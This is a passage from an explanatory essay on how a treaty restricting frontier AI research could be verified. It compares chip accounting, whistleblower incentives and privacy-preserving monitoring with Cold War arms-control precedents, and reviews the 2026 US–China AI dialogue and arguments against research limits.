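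The measured rate of change depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of modern models whose efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. An inspector who picked the wrong baseline could badly misjudge the rate, as analysts would have misjudged Soviet tests by applying the Nevada formula to them.

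Purchase records are more promising, because few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could subtract the chips they had located from the chips a country had bought, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's growth media. If a country had bought a million H100-equivalents and inspectors could account for 99.9% of them, the missing 1,000 would be too few for a large modern training run but enough for 125 research clusters of eight chips each. The owner could also claim, sometimes truthfully, that the missing chips had broken down.

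### When there is nobody to defect

The Soviet biological programme became known largely because Vladimir Pasechnik told British intelligence about it. To make such disclosures more common, Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families and copying the American financial regulator's reward scheme. That scheme gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so the group to watch is fairly small.

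If each insider had a 1% chance of speaking up in a year, independently of the others, a project with 1,000 people would almost certainly have a leak within the year, while a project with 20 people would have an 18% chance of one. The Soviet case suggests that 1% may be far too high. By Alibek's estimate, about 30,000 people worked for Biopreparat at its peak, and some 15 years passed before Pasechnik defected. If the workforce had been that large throughout, this would be one such defection in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a project of 1,000 people would have about a 2% chance of a similar defection in ten years, or about 4% if Biopreparat's average workforce was half its peak. One defection is weak evidence for a rate, and the Soviet Union was unusually hard to leave, but the case shows that a secret won't necessarily come out just because many people know it.

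AI systems could make this much worse. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project now needs both chips and skilled people, but by then it might need only chips, and a government could run it with a handful of trusted officials. Inspectors would have few researchers to interview, and intelligence agencies could no longer look for specialists who had suddenly stopped publishing.

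Automating AI research would make some monitoring easier. AI systems write out much of their reasoning and code, and software could scan that output on declared chips for signs of forbidden research. People would also object less to constant surveillance of an AI system than of a scientist. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a project could run its automated researchers on undeclared chips.

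Scher therefore also wants to prevent anyone from developing AI systems capable of this research. A treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below some threshold on tests of research skill. He concedes that testers cannot currently establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Companies had already trained systems that did part of this work, so the rule would have to cover existing models as well as new ones.

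### Better monitoring reveals more secrets

Mark Daley argued in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that better technology would not remove the old conflict between checking and spying. He considered a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. This would warn each country of what the other was doing without limiting what either built.

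An inspector checking the size of a run might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company organises its work. Even a series of brief reports that all was well could show how often a laboratory ran experiments. Analysts could combine the reports with satellite images and hiring records, and a rival could store them and reanalyse them years later with better AI. Daley's central claim is that solving one of these problems can make another worse.

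He proposes a standard called "filterability", under which a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to confirm what the system collected, kept and passed on. He considers it conjecture that anyone can meet this standard against a hostile state.

A more hopeful article in Lawfare describes how the United States and China could check each other's compliance without giving up their secrets. Cryptographers have developed ways for one party to run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without showing the data. This would answer part of Daley's objection, because inspectors would not have to read the code. But a proof about one data centre would reveal nothing about an undeclared one. The timing of the proofs might also reveal information.

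Daley also asks which countries would want the agreement. A country that expects to fall behind would welcome advance warning of its rival's progress, but one that expects a lasting lead would lose by giving that warning.

### Definitions and politics

Panda and McKeon (2026), who have experience in nuclear policy, complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while rival states in an arms control treaty check each other's compliance. The MIRI draft needs both, since inspectors would work inside ordinary companies while the American and Chinese governments monitored each other.

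The long dispute over what the ABM Treaty had banned shows that definitions and mechanics are critical, though tedious. A ban on AI research would need very careful wording, because someone who finds a cheaper way to train a medical model may have found a cheaper way to train any model. The treaty would have to specify whether that person had broken the law, and whether it mattered that they had only been thinking about medicine.

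Panda and McKeon also think that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political rather than technical. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control") takes the same view of AI weapons, and points out that many people had doubted New START's inspections could ever be credible. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, puts more weight on technology, which it credits with making the nuclear agreements possible. It calls for new tools to verify limits on AI, including on systems that improve themselves.

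The history supports both to some extent. The missile treaties of the 1970s would hardly have been possible without satellites. But although seismologists could identify underground nuclear tests well enough by the late 1960s, states did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, and it is still not in force.

### The case against restricting AI research

Restricting research has drawbacks even if verification works. Scher and colleagues themselves call it "controversial and normally a bad idea". Under their treaty, countries would give up useful technology, and the United States would give up its lead. They hope to keep the ban narrow, but scientists under threat of prison tend to avoid research close to what is banned, as Japanese physicists did during the occupation. Some of the work that AI researchers avoided might have made AI safer, since they often need capable models to study how such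 models fail.

Enforcement could also do harm. Scher's list of mechanisms includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and polygraphs, although he notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs work. He warns that governments could use such measures for repression or to suppress legitimate research. The more powerful small experiments become, the more people a government would have to watch. Scher and colleagues reply that if research continues, ordinary home computers will eventually become dangerous, and that it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict. They also think superintelligence would concentrate power far more than their treaty would.

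Scher and colleagues' replies depend on how likely a catastrophe is. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. That is a large share, but most respondents thought the chance was lower. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, or expects companies to learn to control their systems along the way, could reasonably prefer to regulate only the largest training runs or to test models before release. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so waiting for a clearer warning may mean acting too late.

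### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also planned a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Erica Lonergan, in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), pointed out that these arrangements included no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She described them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

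Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November that the dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. That could be a useful start on joint calibration, since each side would learn how the other measures what a model can do. The incident channel resembles the 1988 agreement on missile launches, which gives each side notice of the other's tests without limiting them. But unlike an incident report, which comes after something has gone wrong, a launch notice comes beforehand and helps the other side watch the test.

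President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even a written agreement would have limited how armies use AI, not what anyone may research.

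Neither government had publicly proposed a research limit by late November. Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, although he also said people had to watch it carefully. According to VOA, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027.
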